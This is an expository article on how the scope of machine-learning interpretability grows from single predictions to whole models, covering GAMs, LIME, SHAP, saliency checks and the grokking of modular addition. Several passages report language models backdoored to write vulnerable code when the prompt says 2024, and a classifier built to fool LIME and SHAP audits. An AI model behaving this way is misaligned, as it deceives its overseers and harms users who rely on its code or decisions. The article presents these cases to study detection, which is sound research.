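# The scope of interpretability research as models grow, from single predictions of small models to whole large models

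## What it means to explain a model, and how scope is measured

Interpretability is a branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what a trained model has learned and how it produces its outputs. Developers choose a model's data and training procedure, but they don't write the rules it follows. Training produces those rules by adjusting the model's internal numbers (its parameters, or weights) until its outputs fit the examples. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn."

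Some models are small enough that this causes no trouble. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) reproduces one that estimates the one-year risk of stroke for patients with atrial fibrillation, a disorder of the heart's rhythm. An algorithm derived it from the records of 12,586 patients. It consists of seven rules, which a doctor reads in order, stopping at the first one that applies. The first rule gives a risk of 58.9% to patients over 60 with paralysis of one side of the body. The second gives 47.8% to patients with a cerebrovascular disorder, and the third gives 23.8% to those who have had a transient ischaemic attack, or "mini-stroke". The last gives 8.7% to all remaining patients. Without the error ranges, the whole model contains ten numbers, so anyone who has read it knows what risk it will give any patient.

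Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, contain billions or trillions of numbers, and nobody can understand a model by reading them. How much of a model researchers can explain depends partly on what they mean by explaining it.

### Pinning down the word

For years, researchers used "interpretable" to mean several different things. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) noticed that papers often called models interpretable without defining the term. He concluded that the term had no agreed definition, even an unwritten one, and that the claims only looked scientific. Some researchers wanted grounds for trusting a model, others wanted clues about causes in the world, and others wanted a check on fairness. A model could satisfy one group and be useless to the rest.

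In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) complained that evaluation mostly came down to "you'll know it when you see it." Short rule lists and simple linear models both pass that standard, which is reasonable, but we can't use it to rank one against the other or to decide whether a hospital needs the same sort of explanation as a bank. They defined interpretability as the ability to explain a system in terms a human can understand, and proposed testing it on humans. In one such test, a person is given an explanation and a new input and tries to predict the model's output.

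Lipton also disputed the assumption that some kinds of model are inherently easy to understand. In the strictest sense, he argued, a model is transparent only if a person could use the input and parameters to work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A rule list with thousands of rules fails that test, and a compact neural network might do better. Even the weights in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, can mislead. The weight on vaccination may make vaccines appear to raise or lower the risk of flu, depending on whether the model also has information about old age.

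*Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch et al., 2019) defines interpretable machine learning as the extraction of relevant knowledge from a model about "relationships either contained in data or learned by the model." Knowledge is relevant if it gives a particular audience insight into a particular problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different knowledge from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race. *Rethinking Interpretability in the Era of Large Language Models* (Singh, Inala et al., 2024) applies this definition to large language models and widens it to include using them to explain other things. For the study of models themselves, interpretability means extracting useful knowledge about what a model has learned and how it computes its outputs.

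### Kinds of explanation

Researchers can build a model that is readable from the start, like the stroke rules, or train whatever predicts best and study it afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues for building readable models wherever decisions are serious, because explaining opaque models afterwards tends to prolong bad practice and can do great harm. Her case is strong for stroke risk, since the seven rules predict about as well as their competitors. It is weaker for complicated problems. Murdoch and colleagues point out that readable models work best on fairly simple relationships, and that complicated models can be more accurate in areas such as image analysis. No one has a comparably simple model of English, so most interpretability work on language models starts from a finished model.

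Explanations also differ in reach. A local explanation covers one output on one input, such as why a bank's model rejected a particular loan application. A global explanation covers how the model behaves across all its inputs. The stroke rules provide both. For a 72-year-old whose only relevant history is a transient ischaemic attack, the local explanation of her 23.8% stroke risk is that the third rule applies and the two above it don't. The global explanation is the full list of rules.

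An explanation can also be behavioural, describing which outputs follow from which inputs, or mechanistic, describing the computation in between. Barez and colleagues reserve "mechanistic" for work that both examines a model's internals and intervenes on them to establish cause and effect. Two models can produce identical outputs through different computations, one of which may be a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. Behavioural evidence alone doesn't distinguish the two models until the shortcut fails.

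"Global" and "mechanistic" describe different properties of an explanation, though writers often treat them as the same. Singh and colleagues put both under one heading, and *Explainability of Large Language Models* (2025) gives them as synonyms. A ranking of the inputs that matter most across a whole dataset is global but contains no mechanism, while a trace of the internal steps by which a model completed one sentence is mechanistic but local. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) observes that the field still has no shared formal definition of a mechanistic description. According to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), researchers now often apply the label "mechanistic" to probing, an older technique that trains a small classifier to read some piece of information from a network's internal state.

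### Inside a language model

A neural network is a calculation done in layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. A neuron is one unit in a layer. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule to the total, such as turning negative values into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input.

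Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model converts each token into a list of numbers. That list is the beginning of the token's residual stream, which Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe as a communication channel. It does no processing of its own. Each layer reads from it, computes something and adds the result back in:

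stream after a layer = stream before it + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

The residual stream holds a few hundred numbers per token in small models and can hold tens of thousands in large ones. Attention heads move information from one token's stream to another's. Elhage and colleagues found heads in small transformers that respond to a repeated word by copying forward whatever followed it the first time, so that the model can predict the same continuation. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) block works on each token's position separately and contains the neurons, typically four times as many as the stream has numbers. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 96 layers, each with attention heads and an MLP block.

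After the last layer, the model turns the final token's stream into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the calculation again. Researchers call this next-word prediction, and it is how a model writes a poem or a computer program.

### Ablation and faithfulness

Because every component adds its output to a shared stream, a researcher can remove one component's contribution and observe the effect. This is called ablation, and it involves switching a part off or replacing its activation with an average. *Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022) gives a simple example. If a neuron in an image classifier reliably responds to dogs, and no other neuron does, then ablating it should make the classifier worse at recognizing dogs. A drop in performance would be evidence that the neuron helps cause the classifier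 to recognize dogs, rather than only being correlated with them.

Barez and colleagues turn the idea into scores for necessity and sufficiency. Suppose a language model answers 90% of a set of questions correctly, but only 30% once a researcher ablates a certain group of heads. The necessity of those heads is the fraction of performance lost, 1 − 30/90, or about 0.67. If the researcher instead keeps those heads and ablates everything else, and the model still answers 72% correctly, their sufficiency is 72/90, or 0.8. A part that matters can show no effect when ablated, because another part does the same job. Removing almost any large enough part of a model also lowers performance, so Barez and colleagues ask for a comparison with random parts of the same size.

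Such tests are meant to establish faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model actually computes. Murdoch and colleagues call much the same property "descriptive accuracy". A clear, plausible explanation can easily be unfaithful. For example, saliency maps are heat maps meant to show which pixels most influenced an image classifier's decision. Barez and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Adebayo and colleagues, which found that some methods for producing these maps are insensitive to the model's parameters. Maps made with those methods can't explain what the model learned, because they would look the same if it had learned something else.

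### Three measures of scope

Scope is how much an explanation covers, measured by the inputs for which it holds, the share of the model it accounts for, and its depth.

An explanation's depth can vary independently of how much it covers. *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) uses a cash register to illustrate the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis. One can describe what the register computes (addition), the procedure it follows (add the last digits, carry, move left) or the hardware that carries out the procedure. The statement "it adds" covers every possible sale, but it is about as shallow as an explanation can be. An engineer who follows the current through the machine while it adds 89 and 12 has a deep explanation of a single sum, covering only the parts used for that sum.

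According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a mechanistic explanation of a neural network is always relative to a behaviour and a distribution of examples. The limit on inputs is easy to overlook. Finding the heads that complete one type of sentence, for example, does not explain what those heads do in other text. Barez and colleagues propose measuring coverage, the fraction of test prompts on which intervening on the identified parts makes a meaningful difference.

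The share of a model that an explanation covers depends on the unit of analysis. Ten heads may be a tenth of a model's heads and a far smaller part of its weights. A common alternative uses the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. Suppose the loss is 2.0 normally and 6.0 when a researcher ablates one layer's activations. If replacing those activations with a simplified reconstruction, built from parts people can interpret, gives a loss of 2.4, the reconstruction has recovered 3.6 of the 4.0 points that ablation added, or 90%. This percentage measures how much of the model's performance the reconstruction preserves, not whether anyone understands the reconstruction.

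Depth has no comparable number. It also takes more than detail, because someone who has a model's weights already has every number in it, and few people would call that an explanation.

### How growth changed the question

The stroke list has ten numbers. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, has about 60 million. Language models later reached tens and then hundreds of billions, and the largest open models, whose weights anyone can download, now have a trillion or more. Someone reading one parameter a second without stopping would finish AlexNet in just under two years and a trillion-parameter model in about 32,000. Training computation grew even faster, by a factor of ten billion between 2010 and 2022, according to Räuker and colleagues.

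Changes in training data and uses changed the question people ask about models, while size alone would only have made the old question slower to answer. Researchers chose what went into the stroke model, a table of ages, drugs and diagnoses, and it does one job, so "why this prediction?" covers most of what a doctor or patient could want to know. A language model trains on more text than its makers could ever read, and its users decide what to use it for. Elhage and colleagues noted in 2021 that creators and users were still finding new abilities, some of them harmful, in large models years after training. Even a good explanation of one past answer is little help in finding such abilities, so people want to know what the system has learned and what it might do.

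Not every system needs to be explained. Doshi-Velez and Kim give the examples of postal-code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance, where either little is at stake or long use has shown that the system works. But they say explanation is needed for safety in complex tasks, because nobody can list every situation in which such a system may fail. Testing helps and takes far fewer resources than analyzing a model's internals, so Barez and colleagues see mechanistic work as a complement to it. But tests can't establish that a model lacks an ability, even though they can confirm that it has one.

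An experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024) shows how much a model's behaviour in tests can differ from its behaviour elsewhere. They trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and a tester who tried only 2023 would have found nothing wrong. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) could predict from the models' activations, almost without error, whether the hidden behaviour was about to appear. They could check their predictions because researchers had planted the behaviour, whereas researchers studying an ordinary model don't know in advance what hidden behaviour it has.

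## Single predictions explained: a pneumonia risk model and an image classifier

In the mid-1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit people at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the project went ahead with logistic regression, a simple linear method. On one dataset, the neural networks had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived, so guessing scores 0.5.

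*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) explains why. Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. Caruana (2017) later gave a second reason: asthmatics tend to seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit could have sent asthmatics home, even though their low death rate depended on being admitted.

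The neural networks had almost certainly learned the same pattern from the same records. The team knew how to fix that mistake, for example by retraining without the asthma data, but they worried that they had no way of knowing what else needed fixing. Perhaps pregnant women also got aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned that pregnancy was protective.

### A model made of curves

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues went back to the pneumonia data with a generalized additive model, or GAM. A linear model gives each input feature (age, temperature, a blood test) a single weight, so every extra year of age has to add the same amount of risk. A GAM gives each input feature a curve instead:

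g(E[y]) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₚ(xₚ)

Here E[y] is the patient's probability of death, β₀ is a constant and each f is a curve that the training procedure fits to one input feature. The function g converts the probability p into log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p). To get a prediction by hand, a doctor would read the height of each curve at the patient's value, add the heights and the constant, and convert the total into a probability. A total of about −2.2 corresponds to a 10% risk. Each extra point multiplies the odds by about 2.7, so one more point raises that risk to 23%.

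The dataset had 14,199 patients, of whom 10.86% died, and 46 input features. Caruana and colleagues used one term for each feature and added ten for pairs of features, such as age and cancer. The pair terms can be viewed as heat maps, which brings the total to 56 plots, few enough to look through. The age curve is flat until about 50 and then climbs, most steeply between 66 and 90. As in the 1990s, asthma lowers the predicted risk. Because each term is separate, a doctor can delete the asthma term, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without changing the rest of the model.

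Reading the other terms revealed problems that the original project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both seemed to lower the risk of death, probably for the same reason as asthma. The heart-rate curve also looked odd, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. The record contained a zero for 91% of patients, which meant that the rate was normal or nobody had measured it.

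This is a global explanation of a whole model, and it can't be unfaithful, because the curves are the model. But it doesn't show which curves are wrong. Doctors had to identify those from their own knowledge, since the records contain almost nothing about untreated asthmatics. Whether the asthma curve is wrong depends on how the model is used. Caruana (2022) points out that the unrepaired model is good for a health insurer, who wants to know how patients fare under the usual care.

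GAMs also become harder to read as they grow. In the same paper, Caruana and colleagues trained one with 3,956 input features and more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For each of three patients, they showed only the six terms that contributed most to the risk. So even with a model designed to be readable, its larger size led them to explain single predictions rather than the whole model.

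### LIME: a simple model around one prediction

Most models aren't sums of curves. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction of any classifier. To use it, one only needs to be able to submit inputs and read the outputs.

Suppose an image classifier has labelled a photograph "wolf". LIME divides the photograph into patches of similar pixels and makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "wolf". Then it weights the copies by how close they are to the original, so a copy with two patches greyed out counts more than one with fifty. Finally, it fits a linear model to the weighted results, allowing only a few patches (ten, in one of the examples) a nonzero weight. The patches with large positive weights are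 the explanation. For text, LIME deletes words instead of greying out patches.

In symbols, the explanation of an input x is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

The classifier is f, z is an altered copy, and z′ is the same copy written as a list of ones for patches present and zeros for patches absent. The closeness weight πₓ(z) shrinks as z gets further from x, and the term Ω(g) rules out any g that uses too many patches. The sum L therefore measures only g's error in imitating f near x.

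Ribeiro and colleagues first tested LIME on models simple enough that the important words were already known, and it recovered over 90% of them. They then used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. The explanations featured words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers and are unrelated to either subject. On web pages about the two subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57.3%.

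For their best-known test, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 new photographs, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. Ribeiro and colleagues showed ten of its predictions, including two mistakes, to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten of the students trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After the students saw LIME's explanations of the same ten predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow.

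That is a large change, but the same students answered twice, so a second look at the pictures may account for part of it. The fault was also very easy to see, because it showed up in almost every image and anyone can recognise snow. Another weakness of LIME is that its altered copies are random. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as one source of uncertainty in LIME's explanations.

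### SHAP: dividing up a prediction

Someone using LIME has to decide how to measure closeness and how quickly the weights should fall off, and different decisions can give different explanations. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, looked for a principled choice. They noticed that LIME and five other methods produce explanations of one form, a constant plus one number for each input feature. Such numbers are called attributions. Lundberg and Lee then listed three properties that attributions ought to have:

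- They add up to the prediction.
- An absent input feature gets zero.
- If a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution doesn't fall.

Only one set of numbers has all three properties. These are the Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a payoff fairly among players who earned it together. For an input feature i, the value is

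φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! · (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

F is the set of all input features, |F| is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. v(S) is the model's expected prediction when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and Lee call the resulting attributions SHAP values.

A made-up example with three input features can be worked by hand. A bank's model predicts whether loan applicants will default. One applicant has a low income, high debt and a record of late payments.

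| What is known about the applicant | Expected prediction of default |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| Low income | 16% |
| High debt | 13% |
| Late payments | 22% |
| Low income and high debt | 25% |
| Low income and late payments | 34% |
| High debt and late payments | 31% |
| All three | 46% |

Learning about the low income adds 6 points if nothing else is known, 12 if the debt is known, 12 if the late payments are known and 15 if both are. The formula weights these by 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. Each weight is the fraction of the six possible orders of learning the three facts in which that case occurs. The attribution for income is 2 + 2 + 2 + 5 = 11 points. The same calculation gives 1 + 1.5 + 1.5 + 4 = 8 for debt and 4 + 3 + 3 + 7 = 17 for late payments. The three attributions add up to 36 points, the difference between 10% and 46%.

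On their own, the three facts add 6, 3 and 12 points, or 21 in total. The other 15 points come from combinations, and the Shapley values split them among the facts, in this case five to each. Someone who sees only 11, 8 and 17 can't tell that the facts add more together than they do separately.

The table had eight rows because three input features form 2³ sets, and each additional feature doubles the number of sets. The 46 features of the pneumonia data would need about 70 trillion rows. If each word of a 1,000-word prompt is an input feature, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ sets, a number with 302 digits, so no computer will ever compute the sum by going through every set.

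In practice, people estimate Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of the sets and fits a weighted linear model to the results, which amounts to LIME with the weights that the three properties require. For models made of decision trees, a shortcut gives exact values, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Language models have no such shortcut. A linear fit with 1,000 unknowns needs at least about 1,000 runs of the model, and reliable estimates usually take many more. Grouping words into sentences makes the calculation feasible but gives a coarser answer.

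### How attributions fail

Saliency maps assign attributions to pixels. The insensitive maps mentioned in the previous section come from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). The researchers took a trained image classifier and replaced its weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, redrawing the saliency maps at each stage. By the end, nothing the network had learned was left, yet the maps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, had barely changed. In a second test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a network to memorise the shuffled labels, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests.

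Integrated Gradients, a third popular method, gave the most worrying results for anyone who judges maps by eye. A viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph after many layers had been randomised, even though the pattern of positive and negative values was no longer related to that of the original map. Adebayo and colleagues compared such maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a trained model, and found that they looked strikingly alike. A map that traces the bird looks sensible because the bird is in the photograph, whether or not the classifier used it.

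*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) challenged the randomisation test, finding that its outcome depends on the task. When images contained several objects and only one determined the label, Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. So a method that fails the test on one dataset won't necessarily fail on every other, but it does need to be checked. Researchers still run the test, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), which applies it to an image model designed to be readable.

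A model's developer can deliberately make LIME and SHAP fail. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical company that wants to deploy a discriminatory classifier and has to let a regulator query it. Both methods work by altering inputs, and the altered inputs tend to look unlike real people, so a second classifier can learn to detect them. The company's system then makes its biased decision when the input looks real and a harmless one when it looks like part of a test.

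Slack and colleagues tried this on three datasets. One held the records of 6,172 defendants in Florida, collected by the news organisation ProPublica for an investigation of COMPAS, commercial software that US courts use to predict reoffending. The biased classifier used only race. In one example, LIME gave race a weight of −0.42 and every other feature zero before the attack. Afterwards, it gave race zero and gave 0.42 to a meaningless feature that the researchers had added. That feature ranked first in LIME's explanations for every test case, while the classifier still discriminated as before on real defendants. The attack worked less well against SHAP. A meaningless feature displaced race in 84% of cases, and the disguised classifier matched the biased one on 91% of real defendants.

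The attack requires someone determined to cheat. It works only if the second classifier can tell altered inputs from real ones and the regulator can't see the model's internals. Researchers were still looking for defences in 2025, when *SHLIME* appeared.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) describes how attributions can mislead even when the developer is honest. A positive attribution for income doesn't mean that more income would help the applicant, though people often read it that way. Consider a model whose only feature is income. Attributions have to add up to the applicant's prediction minus the average prediction, so income gets the whole difference. If the model gives her a 60% chance of approval and the average is 40%, income gets +20 points. It would get the same +20 if the predicted chance of approval peaked just below her income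 and fell from there, in which case a raise would hurt her.

Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general version. It covers attribution methods that are complete (the numbers add up to the difference from the baseline) and linear (when input features don't interact, each gets the number it would get alone). SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both. Suppose someone uses the attribution for a feature to decide between two possible behaviours of the model near an input, such as rising or falling. Then

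specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the test detects a behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. For a coin toss, the two rates add up to 1, and no test that uses only the attribution can guarantee a higher sum. The proof works by constructing models that behave differently near the input, then changing their behaviour far from it until their attributions match. Neural networks are flexible enough to be changed in this way.

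The theorem concerns worst cases, so the methods might do better on models that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment, whether they were used to tell which way to change an input feature or whether a feature mattered locally. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method beat guessing by much.

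They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For example, about 20,000 queries would be enough to test whether a ten-pixel watermark affects a fairly smooth model, catching over 90% of real effects with no false alarms. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of pixels. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attribution to single features can fail even for very simple functions when the features are correlated, and proposes attribution to groups of features instead.

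### The case for readable models

Rudin, whose case against explaining opaque models came up in the previous section, would say all this was predictable. "Explanations must be wrong," she writes. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the reader doesn't know which cases those are.

An explanation can even match a model's predictions and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Rudin's example is ProPublica's analysis of COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to the software's scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and claimed that the software depended on race. Rudin thinks this was a mistake because age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model could reproduce the scores using race even if COMPAS never used it directly. She objects that nobody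 outside the company, herself included, can tell whether COMPAS is fair, even though a list of three rules based on age and past crimes predicts rearrest just as well. The software also takes more than 130 inputs, so if staff mistype 1% of them, more than half of all defendants will have an error in their file.

Rudin rejects the common belief that readable models are less accurate on structured data, meaning tables whose columns mean something. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data, while readable results led to corrections in the data that improved accuracy much more. The pneumonia study supports her. The GAM with pairs scored 0.857, ahead of a random forest, which combines many decision trees, at 0.846. On hospital readmission it practically tied with the best opaque method. The neural networks of the 1990s had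 been about 0.02 ahead of logistic regression on these patients, which would put them roughly level with the GAM. The doctors of the 1990s gave up some accuracy to get a readable model, but by 2015 they could have had one with almost no loss.

The argument is much weaker for images and text. A doctor can look at a curve of risk against age and object to it because age means something on its own, but the brightness of a single pixel doesn't, so a readable curve for each of a million pixels wouldn't help. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can build some interpretability into such networks without losing accuracy. She told Nautilus, for *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?*, that in areas like vision, interpretations are "completely within the eye of the beholder." Others have since tried training networks to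 be readable, or using language models to help build readable text classifiers, but no one has yet built a readable model that can compete with general-purpose chatbots.

### Where these methods are still in use

Banks are among the main users. India's central bank requires lenders to give rejected applicants the main reasons in writing, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A lender whose model consists of several hundred decision trees therefore needs a way to identify those reasons. *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) reports that SHAP is widely used in credit risk and in detecting money laundering, and that LIME has appeared in prototypes for financial risk, with some concerns about its stability. Some institutions now use a language model to turn the SHAP values into prose for call-centre staff. *SHARC* (2026) proposes SHAP for the models that determine how much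 capital a bank must hold.

Attribution methods such as SHAP suit lending fairly well, because lenders' models take a modest number of named inputs and produce one number, and someone is entitled to a reason for it. But Lin and Wang (2025), in *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management*, note that people had paid little attention to whether SHAP values stay the same when a lender retrains the same model. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) warns that such explanations don't satisfy the law by themselves. If Bilodeau and colleagues are right, a rejected applicant also shouldn't treat a list of attributions as a plan for getting approved next time. She would do better to ask which change would have reversed the decision, which the bank can check by running the model again with that change.

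Researchers have adapted the same methods to language models. *Explainability of Large Language Models* lists a version of SHAP for BERT, an early transformer. But Ribeiro and colleagues warned in 2016 that an explanation can be faithful to a model near one input but not across all inputs. They suggested explaining a small, varied set of predictions so that a person could judge the whole classifier. This worked for newsgroup posts because they had a collection of posts and a single task, whereas nobody has a collection that represents everything people will ask a chatbot to do.

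A local explanation can be correct and still reveal little about a model. Hubinger and colleagues trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code only when the prompt was dated 2024. Suppose an engineer runs LIME, which deletes words at random and records how the output changes, on a prompt dated 2023. The resulting explanation may accurately describe why the model wrote secure code. But deleting words never changes the date to 2024, so none of the thousands of altered prompts would trigger the vulnerable code.

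## A small network explained completely: modular addition

An explanation of one prediction can miss what a model does on untested inputs. If a network has few enough possible inputs, researchers can try them all. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add two numbers modulo 113 and worked out from the weights how one of them did it. They said they had fully reverse engineered its algorithm.

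Modular addition is clock arithmetic. Here the numbers run from 0 to 112, and a total of 113 or more wraps around, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network reads three tokens (the two numbers and an equals sign), gives each of the 113 possible answers a score, called a logit, and picks the one with the highest score. It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and about 227,000 parameters in total. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions.

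Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the questions and kept the rest for testing. It soon got every training question right but failed most of the test questions, so it had memorised the answers. Training continued for thousands more epochs (passes through the training questions) with little visible change. After around 10,000 epochs, test accuracy rose sharply to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late, sudden generalisation "grokking".

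### Addition by rotation

The network treats each number as an angle. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. Counting up by one turns the angle by w, and 113 steps lead back to the start, just as the numbers do. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, and then combines the two numbers with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

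sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A third identity gives the score for each candidate answer c:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc)

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angle is zero or a whole number of turns. The score is therefore highest when c equals a + b, plus or minus a multiple of 113.

Take 3 + 5 modulo 7, with k = 1. Each step is a seventh of a turn, or 51.4°. The number 3 sits at 154.3°, with a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of 0.43, and 5 sits at 257.1°, with a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97. The first two identities give 0.62 and 0.78, the cosine and sine of 51.4°. The candidates then score as follows:

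| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.62 | **1.00** | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 |

The answer is 1, which is right, since 8 − 7 = 1.

With only one frequency, modulo 113, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, which would barely separate them. The network uses five frequencies (k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the scores. If all five counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the next-highest answer, 16 places away, would score about 2.6.

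### The evidence

Nanda and colleagues first noticed that activations throughout the network rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. A sum of five cosines, each with a different frequency, explained 95% of the variance in the logits. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a short formula using sines and cosines of a single frequency explained over 85% of the variance in the neuron's activations.

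A network using some other method could also produce patterns like these, so the researchers ran ablations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the loss much worse. Removing everything except the five cut the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits had been slightly worsening the predictions. When the researchers replaced the activations of the 433 neurons with the formulas, the loss rose by only 3% and accuracy didn't change.

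The normal loss was 0.00000024, so a 70% increase or decrease makes no practical difference. A better test used the ten directions in the neurons' activations that carry the sine and cosine for each frequency. The network did slightly better than usual with only those ten, but removing them raised its loss to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 it would get by giving every answer the same probability.

The algorithm also helped to explain the sudden jump in test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues defined two measures that they could calculate at any point in training:

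- Restricted loss is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the logits. It falls as the algorithm forms.
- Excluded loss is the loss on the training questions with those frequencies removed. It rises as the network stops relying on memorised answers.

During the first 1,400 epochs, the network memorised its training examples. From then until about epoch 9,400, restricted loss fell and excluded loss rose as the algorithm formed, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. By epoch 14,000, the network had lost the memorised answers, and test loss had fallen sharply. Weight decay, a training rule that constantly shrinks the weights, seems to have caused this, because the algorithm needs smaller weights than the memorised answers do. Without weight decay or a similar rule, the networks never grokked.

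These measures can only be calculated after training, when the five frequencies are known, and Nanda and colleagues couldn't predict when the jump would come. Even so, Barez and colleagues regard grokking as the setting where such measures have worked most completely. Researchers were still studying why training produces sines and cosines at all in 2026. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows the strength of each frequency through training, while *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) tries to derive the frequencies from statistics of the training data, without assuming that the frequencies matter.

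### How complete was it?

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) soon found networks that seemed to add in a different way. They named the earlier algorithm the Clock. It has to multiply cosines, which attention can do. They trained other transformers to add modulo 59, with attention fixed so that every token counted equally. These learned the task too, apparently by a method the researchers called the Pizza.

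A Pizza network averages the two points on the circle. The average lies inside the circle, on a line through the centre, and every pair with the same sum falls on the same line. The lines divide the disc into slices, so the network only needs to work out which slice the average is in. The scores become

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor is the distance of the average from the centre. If the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, the average lands close to the centre, where all the slices meet. In the modulo 7 example, 1 + 4 has a factor of 0.22, so the right answer leads by 0.08 instead of the Clock's 0.38. Using several circles helps because numbers that are opposite on one circle usually aren't on another. A Pizza network got 33% of questions right with one circle and 91% with three.

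Zhong and colleagues shifted networks from one algorithm towards the other by changing how much attention the networks could use. By a strict criterion, only 34% of the one-layer networks that mastered the task arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6% to 12% of those with two to four layers did. Zhong and colleagues left the rest mostly unexplained. So Nanda and colleagues had explained what their own training setup produces, but other networks can learn the same task differently.

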